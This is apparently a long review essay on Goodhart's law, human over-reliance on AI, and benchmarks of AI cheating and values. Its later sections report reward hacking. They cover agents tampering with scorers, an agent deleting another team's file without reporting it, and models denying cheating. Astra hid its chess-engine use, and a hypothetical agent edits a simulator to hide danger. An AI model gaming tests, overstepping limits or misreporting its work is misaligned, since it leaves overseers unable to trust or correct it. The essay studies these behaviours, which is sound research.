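The bracketed term reflects how hard it is to pick out one safe outcome. Dividing by $p$ multiplies that difficulty by the length of the contingency plan. The agent's plan needs alternatives because most safe outcomes on any list will turn out to be unattainable.

The bound depends heavily on the values assumed. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $q$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a million, a safe goal needs about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues get impractically large amounts by supposing that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

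The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns the value of one learns nothing about the others. An extended version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Human values don't fit either assumption, since someone who learns that people in Leeds dislike being lonely can make a good guess about people in Lyon. The result is therefore a convincing argument against listing good outcomes one by one, but a much weaker one against a system that has learned general patterns from human writing.

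A second result in the paper is more encouraging. Under a mild condition, however little information a goal contains, some proxy optimised to some limited degree does better than the uninformed agent. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". In one of their examples, an agent maintains software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. A very capable agent might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edit the simulator to hide the danger. A less capable agent couldn't do this, but might still fix some bugs. They prove that a right amount of capability exists, but don't provide a way to find it.

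### Scores with a few very large errors

Another approach models the errors in the score rather than the attributes. The score is $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the error. Suppose the hospital's supplier tries a million ways of handling referrals and picks the one with the best score. That one may score highest because it is good for patients, because error inflates its score, or both.

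Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, show that selecting candidates by a measure keeps improving the goal if the goal and the measure's error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. For example, if the two are independent and the goal has four times the variance of the error, about 80% of a very high score comes from the goal. As selection gets stronger, the measure becomes worse at ranking the top candidates, but the goal keeps rising. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

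The outcome is worse if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. For example, the scores for most ways of handling referrals might be slightly wrong, while a terrible policy, refusing everyone who would have to wait, gets a perfect score. The harder the supplier searches, the more likely it is to find a policy like that.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Harm can follow when the measure's error has a heavier tail than the goal. For such cases, they suggest a rough limit on how narrowly one can safely select. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half, and at 0.99 it is the top 14%. Safely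 picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few measures of anything people care about reach.

Nobody can check directly which case they are in, because measuring the error requires knowing the true goal. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance. They regard the harmful form as a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on how far developers optimise these systems, either by stopping training early or by restricting what the model can represent.

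Uncertainty about how heavy the tail is doesn't show that it is heavy, so it supports caution more than it supports expecting disaster. The effect also depends on where large errors occur. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors tend to occur where the true goal is low. For high scores, the expected goal then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where $m$ is the minimum score and a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. Doubling $m$ cuts the expected goal to a quarter when $b$ is 3 and to a sixteenth when $b$ is 5, so the expected goal falls faster with the lighter tail. It may be more useful to ask whether the policies that inflate a measure are also the ones that hurt people most, as with turning patients away.

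### Rewards that mistake means for ends

A goal can also go wrong by rewarding things that people want only as a means to something else. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study a world with three states: an ordinary one, an unpleasant one, and a very good one that can be reached only through the unpleasant one.

Money fits this structure. Suppose an ordinary week is worth 0 and a week of tedious overtime is worth −1, but the overtime pays for a family reunion worth 100. The chance to work overtime comes up in about one ordinary week in a hundred, and after the reunion life goes back to normal. Someone who takes each chance and then holds the reunion averages 0.97 a week. Now suppose a machine manages this person's life, and the only error in its reward is that it scores a week of overtime at 5 instead of −1. It can get 5 a week by keeping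 the person at work forever, or about 1 a week by letting the reunions happen. It chooses permanent overtime, and the person's true average is −1, the worst possible.

The error of 6 points is small compared with the 100 points for the reunion. It does so much damage in this example because the good state can't be visited often, while the useful state can be repeated indefinitely although it is worth less than average in itself. If the family could meet every other week, the machine would let them, and if the person enjoyed the overtime, the mistake would do much less harm.

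The paper also explains where such errors come from. People often choose things for their consequences, as when someone who dislikes vegetables eats them for their health. A common method of learning rewards from human choices assumes that people choose what they enjoy at the time, so it confuses the value of the means with the value of the end. In one hypothetical example, an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder learns to reward patients for resisting a compulsion for a minute. Because patients leave once they are cured, the AI keeps them practising that first minute.

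*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes how a social media user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for the recommendation system, then daily active users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue for the market. Each plausibly leads to the next or indicates it, but nobody further up the chain checks whether the user has found meaningful connection.

### What the models assume

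The theorem about omitted attributes assumes a strict trade-off, in which giving up some meaning always frees resources for output, but often it doesn't. If rested, cheerful people work better, output might be $x$ multiplied by the fourth root of $y$. A system that maximised output would then leave 20 of the 100 units for meaning, because leaving less would reduce output. This is a small example of implicit alignment, and it disappears in the same way once machines do the work. Output then no longer depends on how anyone feels, and the same system sets $y$ to zero.

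The models also assume a single strong optimiser, with no competing systems. A real community has employers, theatres, churches and unions, and some of them pursue what others neglect, so the models can't show whether the neglected goods would survive there. That depends largely on whether the institutions' proxies omit different things. If every institution rewards only what it can count, having more of them won't help, and competition may make each one optimise harder.

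Most of the theorems concern the limit as optimisation continues forever, and Neth notes that they don't establish how quickly that limit is approached. A proxy that fails after 500 years of optimisation isn't much of a threat if people revise it every decade. The assumption that the goal stays fixed is therefore probably the most important one, because people normally change goals that turn out badly.

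### Machines that are unsure or that stop early

A machine can be uncertain about its goal. Suppose the community's system assigns a 50% chance to meaning mattering as much as output and a 50% chance to it not mattering at all. To maximise expected value, it will choose 80 and 20, just as if it had given meaning half its proper weight, and the true value will be 13.4 instead of 10. A better option, which Marklund and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper, is for an agent to question its designers about outcomes it is unsure of, accept feedback as it acts and keep updating its goal. They leave open when this would be enough to avert catastrophe.

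Uncertainty helps only with possibilities to which the machine gives enough weight. If it gives meaning a 10% chance of mattering, $y$ falls to about 1. If meaning isn't among its hypotheses, it has no reason to ask about it and sets $y$ to zero. This remedy therefore works best against the no-motive reading of premise 3 and worst against the no-concept reading.

A machine can be designed to stop at "good enough" without any information about what its goal leaves out. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as *quantilizers*, which pick at random from the best fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the top one. If the community's system chose at random from the tenth of possible divisions with the most output, the average true value would be 11.9; if it chose from the top half, the average would be 13.3. Both averages are lower than the value of the even split but higher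 than 10. Under the logarithmic formula, both methods replace an unlimited loss with a limited one.

Software that stops at good enough produces less output, so a firm that uses it gives its rivals the yearly advantage $s$ from the earlier market-share example.

### Why gradual handover weakens correction

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two main remedies. One is to have the robot leave every unmentioned attribute as it found it, like the system that kept $y$ at 50 while resources doubled. This works in the model, but it is hard to make a robot protect many things that nobody has written down. The other is for people to give the robot a new proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources, if each new proxy contains the attributes that matter most at the time, and if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Without the assumption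 about waste, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately. Combining regular updates with protection for unmentioned attributes can lead to the best possible state.

Neth objects that choosing the right proxies requires people to know how much each attribute matters in every state, and if they could measure that, they would hardly need proxies. A less demanding approach is to stop whenever things start getting worse and then look for a better proxy. People would then need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, but even that can be hard to tell when effects are delayed or something else could be the cause.

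Suppose the community starts at 20 units of output and 80 of meaning, and its system moves 5 units a year from meaning to output. Value rises from 13.4 to a peak of 14.1 after six years. People who review the system every year can stop it at about that point. People who review it every ten years first look when output is 70 and meaning is 30. Value has fallen to 13.8 by then but is still higher than at the start, so they correctly conclude that the system has done them good, and they renew it. After 16 years no time for meaning is left, and at the second review value is 10.

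Gradual handover makes such mistakes more likely, because the lapsed checks, lost skills and competitive pressure described earlier leave people with fewer reviews and less freedom to act on them. Also, after a generation, few people will remember what 80 units of meaning were like, so they can't easily tell that meaning has fallen.

The theorems about correction are still valid, but they assume that people can notice a loss in time and change the goal when they do, and that assumption no longer holds in these circumstances.

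## Experiments on people who delegate decisions

To correct a machine's goal, people have to keep checking its output and know enough to recognize when it is bad. Experimenters can test whether people do both within an hour, at least for one person at a time. They can also test whether people sometimes prefer a vague goal because it gets them something they wouldn't ask for outright, a possibility the mathematical models leave out.

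### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured something close to it with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together and the bat costs \$1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

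Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. The 80% figure overstates how often this happened, because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. Someone who thought hard about a puzzle, reached the common wrong answer and then saw the same answer from the chatbot would count as having surrendered. The drop from 46% to 32% is better evidence that the chatbot misled people. That drop also includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, so the effect was probably larger when they did.

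The same figures show why using the chatbot could be reasonable. If people treated its answers the same way regardless of its accuracy, a chatbot that was right only 36% of the time would leave them no worse off than working alone. Any decent assistant is right much more often than that, so a habit of accepting its answers would usually help. This supports premise 1 and makes the habit hard to break before the rare case where doing so matters.

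People with the chatbot were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't fall significantly as the number of wrong answers increased. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes another randomised experiment, in which Li and colleagues found that people's confidence followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed raised after the system was gone.

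A reviewer also needs to know when to decline to judge. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Language models trained mainly on text tend to invent such details. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask an AI system declined 6%. In a later experiment, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. People who saw the advice without asking for it behaved similarly.

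The researchers deliberately chose questions and a fairly weak model that would make the advice nearly always wrong, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show how AI affects accuracy in general. It is more worrying for the hospital that participants stopped saying "I don't know". A specialist who can't tell from a letter how ill someone is would normally call the patient in, but a confident recommendation on the screen could remove that doubt without adding any information about the patient. However, these participants were answering puzzles and trivia, and someone who has read referrals for twenty years might resist bad advice better.

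### Learning with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a code library that was new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored about 4 points lower and hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill people need to supervise or overrule a machine that writes it. The other group ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

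The four people who had the assistant write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may reflect the programmers more than their approach. The experiment also tested whether people learn a new skill, not whether they lose an old one. That may be enough for premise 2, since the hospital's bigger problem is the younger specialists who never learned to sort referrals.

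In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants 12 fraction problems, with or without a chatbot that had the answers. Everyone then got three more problems to do alone. People who had the chatbot earlier solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Part of this gap came from a flaw in the design. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants could pass that test by using the chatbot. To fix this, Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 585 people qualified through a short test before the chatbot appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. So the chatbot probably made people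 slightly worse at fractions, but the evidence that it made them give up is weaker. Liu and colleagues report similar effects for reading comprehension in a third experiment. Pay in the fraction experiments did not depend on performance, so participants lost no money by giving up.

In a larger trial at a high school, Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). Those students did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without GPT-4. Liu and colleagues add that a version designed as a tutor did less harm.

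In other trials, by contrast, people learned more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Students with AI then did better on tests taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. An earlier version of the paper put the immediate gain at 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, found that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool improved more than those who practised without it, although forecasters had predicted the opposite.

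These results probably differ because AI replaced different things. People learn less if it does the exercise that builds the skill, but a good explanation or example may teach them more than struggling alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also concludes from earlier experiments that the effect varies substantially with how the interaction is designed. Trainees could have learned from the hospital's software if they had judged each letter before reading the software's reasons. Once the managers dropped the objection step, trainees had no reason to read the letters.

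People don't reliably use AI in the way that teaches them most. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available, though they may also have asked because they were struggling. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that help on request can weaken learning even when learners know it harms them.

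### From a lost skill to lost agency

Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments lasted about 15 minutes, so they can't show whether the effect would disappear by the next morning or build up over years of daily use. Over those years, schools and employers could also change how they teach and test people.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period but lacks random assignment. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among those who had qualified for major international contests. According to the paper, this exception arises because qualifying depends on real skill, which filters out people who let AI practise for them. If so, testing people without AI can help institutions that want to identify who still has the skill. The slower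 users may also have relied on AI because they were already falling behind.

Even a permanent loss of skill needn't reduce anyone's agency. Most people can't check a surgeon's technique, but they can choose a different surgeon, complain or sue. Their agency depends on whether somebody independent still has the skill and can act on it. If every specialist at one hospital forgot how to sort referrals, another hospital's specialists could audit the software. If every hospital had bought the software, there might be nobody left who could audit it. An experiment that compares individuals can't detect this difference, because it depends on who else has kept the skill.

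The experiments also provide more evidence about beginners than about experts. Scientific American covers a study suggesting that doctors can lose skills they already had, but that evidence comes from clinics, not a randomised trial.

### Cheating through a vague goal

Premise 3 usually assumes that a value is left out of a machine's goal because nobody can specify it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested a case where the value, honesty, was easy to specify.

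Researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report ten die rolls they saw in private or to instruct a machine, in one of three ways, to report the rolls for them. Participants earned one cent for each dot reported, so honest reporting earned about 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
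| A machine following rules | Specified which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of past reports | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results among those who did.

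Delegation under explicit rules lowered honesty by about 20 percentage points, and replacing the rules with a dial lowered it by about another 60. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people's discomfort at seeing themselves as dishonest. To cheat by rules, a person had to write that a two should be reported as a six, but with the dial they could turn it towards profit and let the machine produce the false reports.

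Another possible explanation is that people who see a setting for profit assume they are allowed to use it. Köbis and colleagues got similar results with different labels, but those labels also mentioned profit. The stakes were also very low, at about 25 cents for complete dishonesty. Still, an effect this large is hard to dismiss, and it fits the hospital example well. A manager who would never write "turn away anyone who would have to wait" might readily tell a supplier to reduce waiting times.

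Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, some for a machine and some for a person. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and people asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked humans. In a version about tax, participants earned money and then declared it, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. They wanted machines to declare 83% of their income and human agents to declare 85%, a small but statistically significant difference. So when people had to put their requests into words, they hardly asked for anything different from a machine, and the vague controls seem to have caused most of the extra cheating.

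But across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now well behind the best, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to each request reduced cheating the most, but this requires somebody to foresee each kind of cheating. Kulveit and colleagues worried about losing soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. An institution that delegates its clerks' work to machines loses a similar, more ordinary safeguard, because clerks can refuse to falsify a form.

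### What people hand over and what they keep

About half of the participants delegated whichever controls they had, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when the controls were vague. People exploited the vague controls but didn't seek them out. After both doing the tasks themselves and delegating them, 74% said they would rather do them personally in future. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who cheated shared it.

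People seem less inclined to do a task themselves when it is hard and help is easy to get. In Marcoccia and colleagues' third experiment, which offered no money for accuracy, participants asked for AI advice on an average of 5.4 of the six film questions. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and in the next pilot about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Many of them probably just wanted to finish and get paid.

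Participants in Köbis and colleagues' experiments didn't have to give up money to keep a task, so the 74% is a preference that cost them nothing to express. A firm that keeps human review, by contrast, may give its rivals a growth advantage $s$ every year. The tasks also weren't consequential decisions. People might be much less willing to delegate a choice about their child's treatment, or they might be relieved to let somebody else make it.

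### Making people decide first

Among remedies whose effects have been measured, pay combined with feedback worked fairly well. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a chance to win \$20 for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They overruled wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants, though they still followed it more often than not. They were also slightly more likely to follow good advice.

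The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues gave people no feedback but paid them ten cents for each correct answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. In their third experiment, this raised accuracy with AI from 10% to 17%, but people still declined only 2% of the questions. They would have earned more on average by declining all of them.

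Feedback is much harder to provide outside a laboratory, because somebody must know the right answer. For example, a hospital that uses software to decide which patients to refer to a specialist finds out what was wrong with the patients it refers, but learns little about the others.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem will get worse as people supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. Overseers have more to follow than they can read, approve one request after another, and gradually stop paying attention. They also lose practice at the work they are supposed to judge. If developers then train the agents on these approvals, they may reward plans that are easy to approve instead of good ones. This would be another case of Goodhart's law, with a tired reviewer's approval as the proxy. This is plausible,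 but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential feedback loop, not an experimental finding.

Under one proposal, overseers would record their own decision before seeing the machine's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. Organisations would rotate staff, have them regularly work without AI, and bar anyone who gains from approval from giving it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that a related approach, feedback that prompts people to reflect on their own thinking, reduces how much they offload to AI assistants.

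When a specialist judges a letter before seeing the recommendation, the software saves no time on that letter. The hospital could perhaps spare the time for one letter in twenty. Smaller changes add less time. Shen and Tamkin's programmers who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes on average, compared with 19.5 minutes for those who had the assistant write everything. The programmers chose these approaches themselves, so the difference is only a rough guide. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI, which gives suppliers a reason not to sell them.

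Planting known errors may be more practical. The hospital could give reviewers letters that a panel had already judged, attach wrong recommendations and see whether the reviewers catch them. This would supply some of the missing feedback and could reveal a decline in skill before it harmed a patient. But managers can plant only the mistakes they have thought of, which don't include cases like that of the man who no longer leaves his flat.

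People adapted to search engines and may also adapt to AI agents, but there is good reason to expect this to be harder. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. Experiments that follow the same overseers for several years would be much more informative about whether people adapt than another fifteen-minute experiment.

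*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes matching the amount of oversight to the task. An agent that drafts an email needs less supervision than one that deletes a database, because people can undo a draft. Tasks whose results are hard to verify need more supervision, and tasks that depend on taste need people to keep explaining what they want. The paper also calls for research on how many agents one person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

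Their most interesting proposal is to have the machine add some of the friction. An agent would recognise when a request breaks no rule but is ambiguous enough to question, then challenge it or ask a person to confirm. In the die-roll experiment, a machine set to favour profit could have asked whether it should report false numbers. To cheat, the participant would then have had to say yes, and the results for explicit rules suggest that many would have refused.

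Judging each task separately could still miss the combined effect of many handovers. A single referral decision might seem to need little oversight, since the family doctor can fairly easily reverse it by writing again. Ten years of such decisions are much harder to reverse if the hospital has trained nobody to make them.

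## Tests of whether AI systems understand and act on human values

An agent that questions ambiguous requests has to know which results people would object to. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates how much it would have to know. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre. The wish comes true, but she is thrown out of the building instead of being carried to safety. The wish didn't mention her health, and a longer wish would leave out something else.

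In tests of current models, the no-concept reading of premise 3 looks weak for language models, and the no-motive reading is true of some models much more than others. Hardly any tests address the wrong-reward reading.

### What Barnett and Yudkowsky disagreed about

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, should make people less worried about specifying values. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant, even when their words allowed a sillier interpretation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had long considered it hard to build a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to being such a function, since anyone could describe an outcome to it and ask whether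 it was good, though he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared whether outcomes were good.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a very intelligent machine could predict human judgements. On his account, the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the machine's goals, and a machine can predict values perfectly without sharing any of them. Defenders of this view add that training tends to remove mistaken beliefs about people, because a machine that holds them will probably make other mistakes too. They argue that training doesn't correct bad values in the same way, because a machine that doesn't care about people can be just as good at a task such as astronomy.

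One critic of Barnett argued that asking GPT-4 what is good no more solves the alignment problem than dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers. Another commenter replied that, unlike a stranger on the phone, a model can be part of the system that makes the decision, with the same information and at the same speed. This is a good reply to the worry that nobody can check a machine's plans quickly enough, but the system still has to act on what the check finds.

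A subtler objection is that better models make every goal easier to specify, including harmful ones, so the relevant question is whether human values have become easier to instil relative to other goals. GPT-4's good answers to ethical questions are little evidence that they have.

Barnett and Yudkowsky were mostly arguing about different readings of premise 3. Barnett's evidence counts against the reading that machines have no concept of human flourishing, while Yudkowsky was defending the reading that they have no motive to promote it. Barnett seems right about the concept, at least for situations that people have often written about. For example, a language model that read the referral letters could easily recognise that a man who no longer leaves his flat has a problem.

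Human values are harder to predict in new situations, which *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls the value generalization problem. It argues that human values are messy and depend on context, so a machine can't reliably infer from past judgements how people would value an unfamiliar outcome. The problem gets worse as machines become more capable, presumably because they can bring about more outcomes that nobody has judged. The participants in the 2023 debate also used "human values" to mean either what people say when asked or what they would conclude after long and careful reflection. A model can learn the first, but no record exists of the second.

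In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, so those concepts are available when later training shapes what the models do. By contrast, evolution could not have made early humans care about genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Carlsmith concludes that this difference makes human-like motives more likely, though far from guaranteed, and still thinks it plausible that current models' motives are quite strange.

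Carlsmith also argues that a safe machine needs much less than a complete set of human values. It has to follow instructions and reject dangerous actions, and it can do both with odd motives, much as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use without processing images the way people do. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a takeover, but it helps less with gradual loss of control, because a machine that safely follows the hospital managers' instructions will pursue short waiting times for as long as they ask it to.

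### How often models cheat

Tests of behavior can distinguish knowing what people want from doing it. The most useful tests for this give a model a task that it can either do properly or appear to do by reward hacking, which means exploiting how the task is scored.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of whether 20 models cheat on tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents worked through 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. An agent cheated if it tampered with the scorer, reached a goal in a way that undermined the goal, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

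| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with openly available weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its exact rank means little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is larger than any plausible error. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

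Levels of cheating vary widely among Google's models and among Anthropic's, which suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a developer builds and trains a particular model. That is encouraging, because developers can probably reduce a fault that varies this much. It also means that the no-motive reading can't be simply true or false of AI in general. The problem a hospital faced would depend heavily on which of these models it bought.

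Other tests give reason for caution about the low scores. The UK's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests on five models without prompting them to cheat, and used an automated monitor to look for cases where they broke the rules or went outside the tests' scope. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The monitor can miss cases, so the institute treats its results as lower bounds.

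The rates also depend on the task, so a model's rate on one set of tasks is a poor guide to its rate on another. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could shorten by skipping checks or guessing answers from stray information, and at least one model never took a shortcut. But MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one test, often by targeting the grading rubric.

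Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspectors and model judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating. Efroni therefore plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect with certainty when one is used. This is much like giving the hospital's reviewers letters with known errors, and it has the same weakness.

### When cheating is a misunderstanding

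Some of this behaviour may come from unclear instructions. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model had to play chess against a very strong program. The prompt said that the test measured "your ability". A chess engine was available on the same computer, and Astra used it in all 20 attempts, winning 19 and drawing one. It did not mention the engine in its final report.

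Hoang then added a short definition of "your own ability" as relying on one's own knowledge and reasoning. After reading it, Astra stopped using the engine and lost all five games. Five games is a small sample, but if Astra had still been using the engine half the time, it would have had only about a 3% chance of never using it in five games.

The result counts against the idea that Astra was simply trying to win, because it gave up certain success once the rule was clear. It also resembles the die-roll experiments, in which people cheated far more when their instructions were vague. Still, many people would have guessed what the first prompt meant, or at least mentioned the engine afterwards. If a model behaves well only when its instructions are unambiguous, people have to find every ambiguity beforehand.

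Missing motives and wrong rewards are also connected. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them when an automatic scorer accepts their work, so an agent that fools the scorer earns the same reward as one that does the task. Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously elsewhere. If so, a carelessly designed reward can worsen a model's behavior well beyond the task it was meant for.

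In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic described most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Results since then fit both views. The best models rarely cheat on Gray Swan's tasks, but nobody has shown that this will continue when the tasks are longer and harder for people to check.

Even a cheating rate of zero would show only that a model does what the people instructing it intend. The hospital's software would have passed a test for cheating if the testers had thought its purpose was to shorten waits.

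### Benchmarks for agency and flourishing

A few benchmarks try to measure something closer to premise 3. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests six behaviours that support users' agency: asking clarifying questions, not manipulating users' values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries. Language models write the users' questions, check that they are suitable and grade the answers.

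Support for agency on the benchmark was low to moderate and varied a lot between developers and behaviours. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, so an average can hide the failure that matters most to a particular user. These behaviours also did not consistently improve as models became more capable or better at following instructions, which is evidence against expecting ordinary progress to solve the problem.

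These models are now more than a year old. Gray Swan's tracker covers some related behaviour in newer models, including sycophancy (flattery) and "dark patterns" (manipulative tactics). Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, tested in November 2026, scored 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns, so these problems persist in the newest models.

Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) wrote or collected 1,229 questions for the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which they describe in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*. The questions cover seven parts of a good life: character, close relationships, happiness, meaning and purpose, health, financial stability, and faith. Specialised language models judge the answers, and the final score is the geometric mean of the seven results.

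The geometric mean is a sensible choice because an ordinary average can hide a very low score on one dimension. Suppose a model scores 90 on six dimensions and 10 on meaning. Its ordinary average is 79, but its geometric mean is 66, and would be zero if the meaning score were zero. Ranking models by geometric mean gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms of their scores, so this benchmark in effect uses the logarithmic formula from the community example.

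However, it protects only the dimensions on the list, and the list is disputable. Many people live well without religion, and a model can reasonably leave faith out of its advice to them. Others would add beauty or political freedom as separate dimensions.

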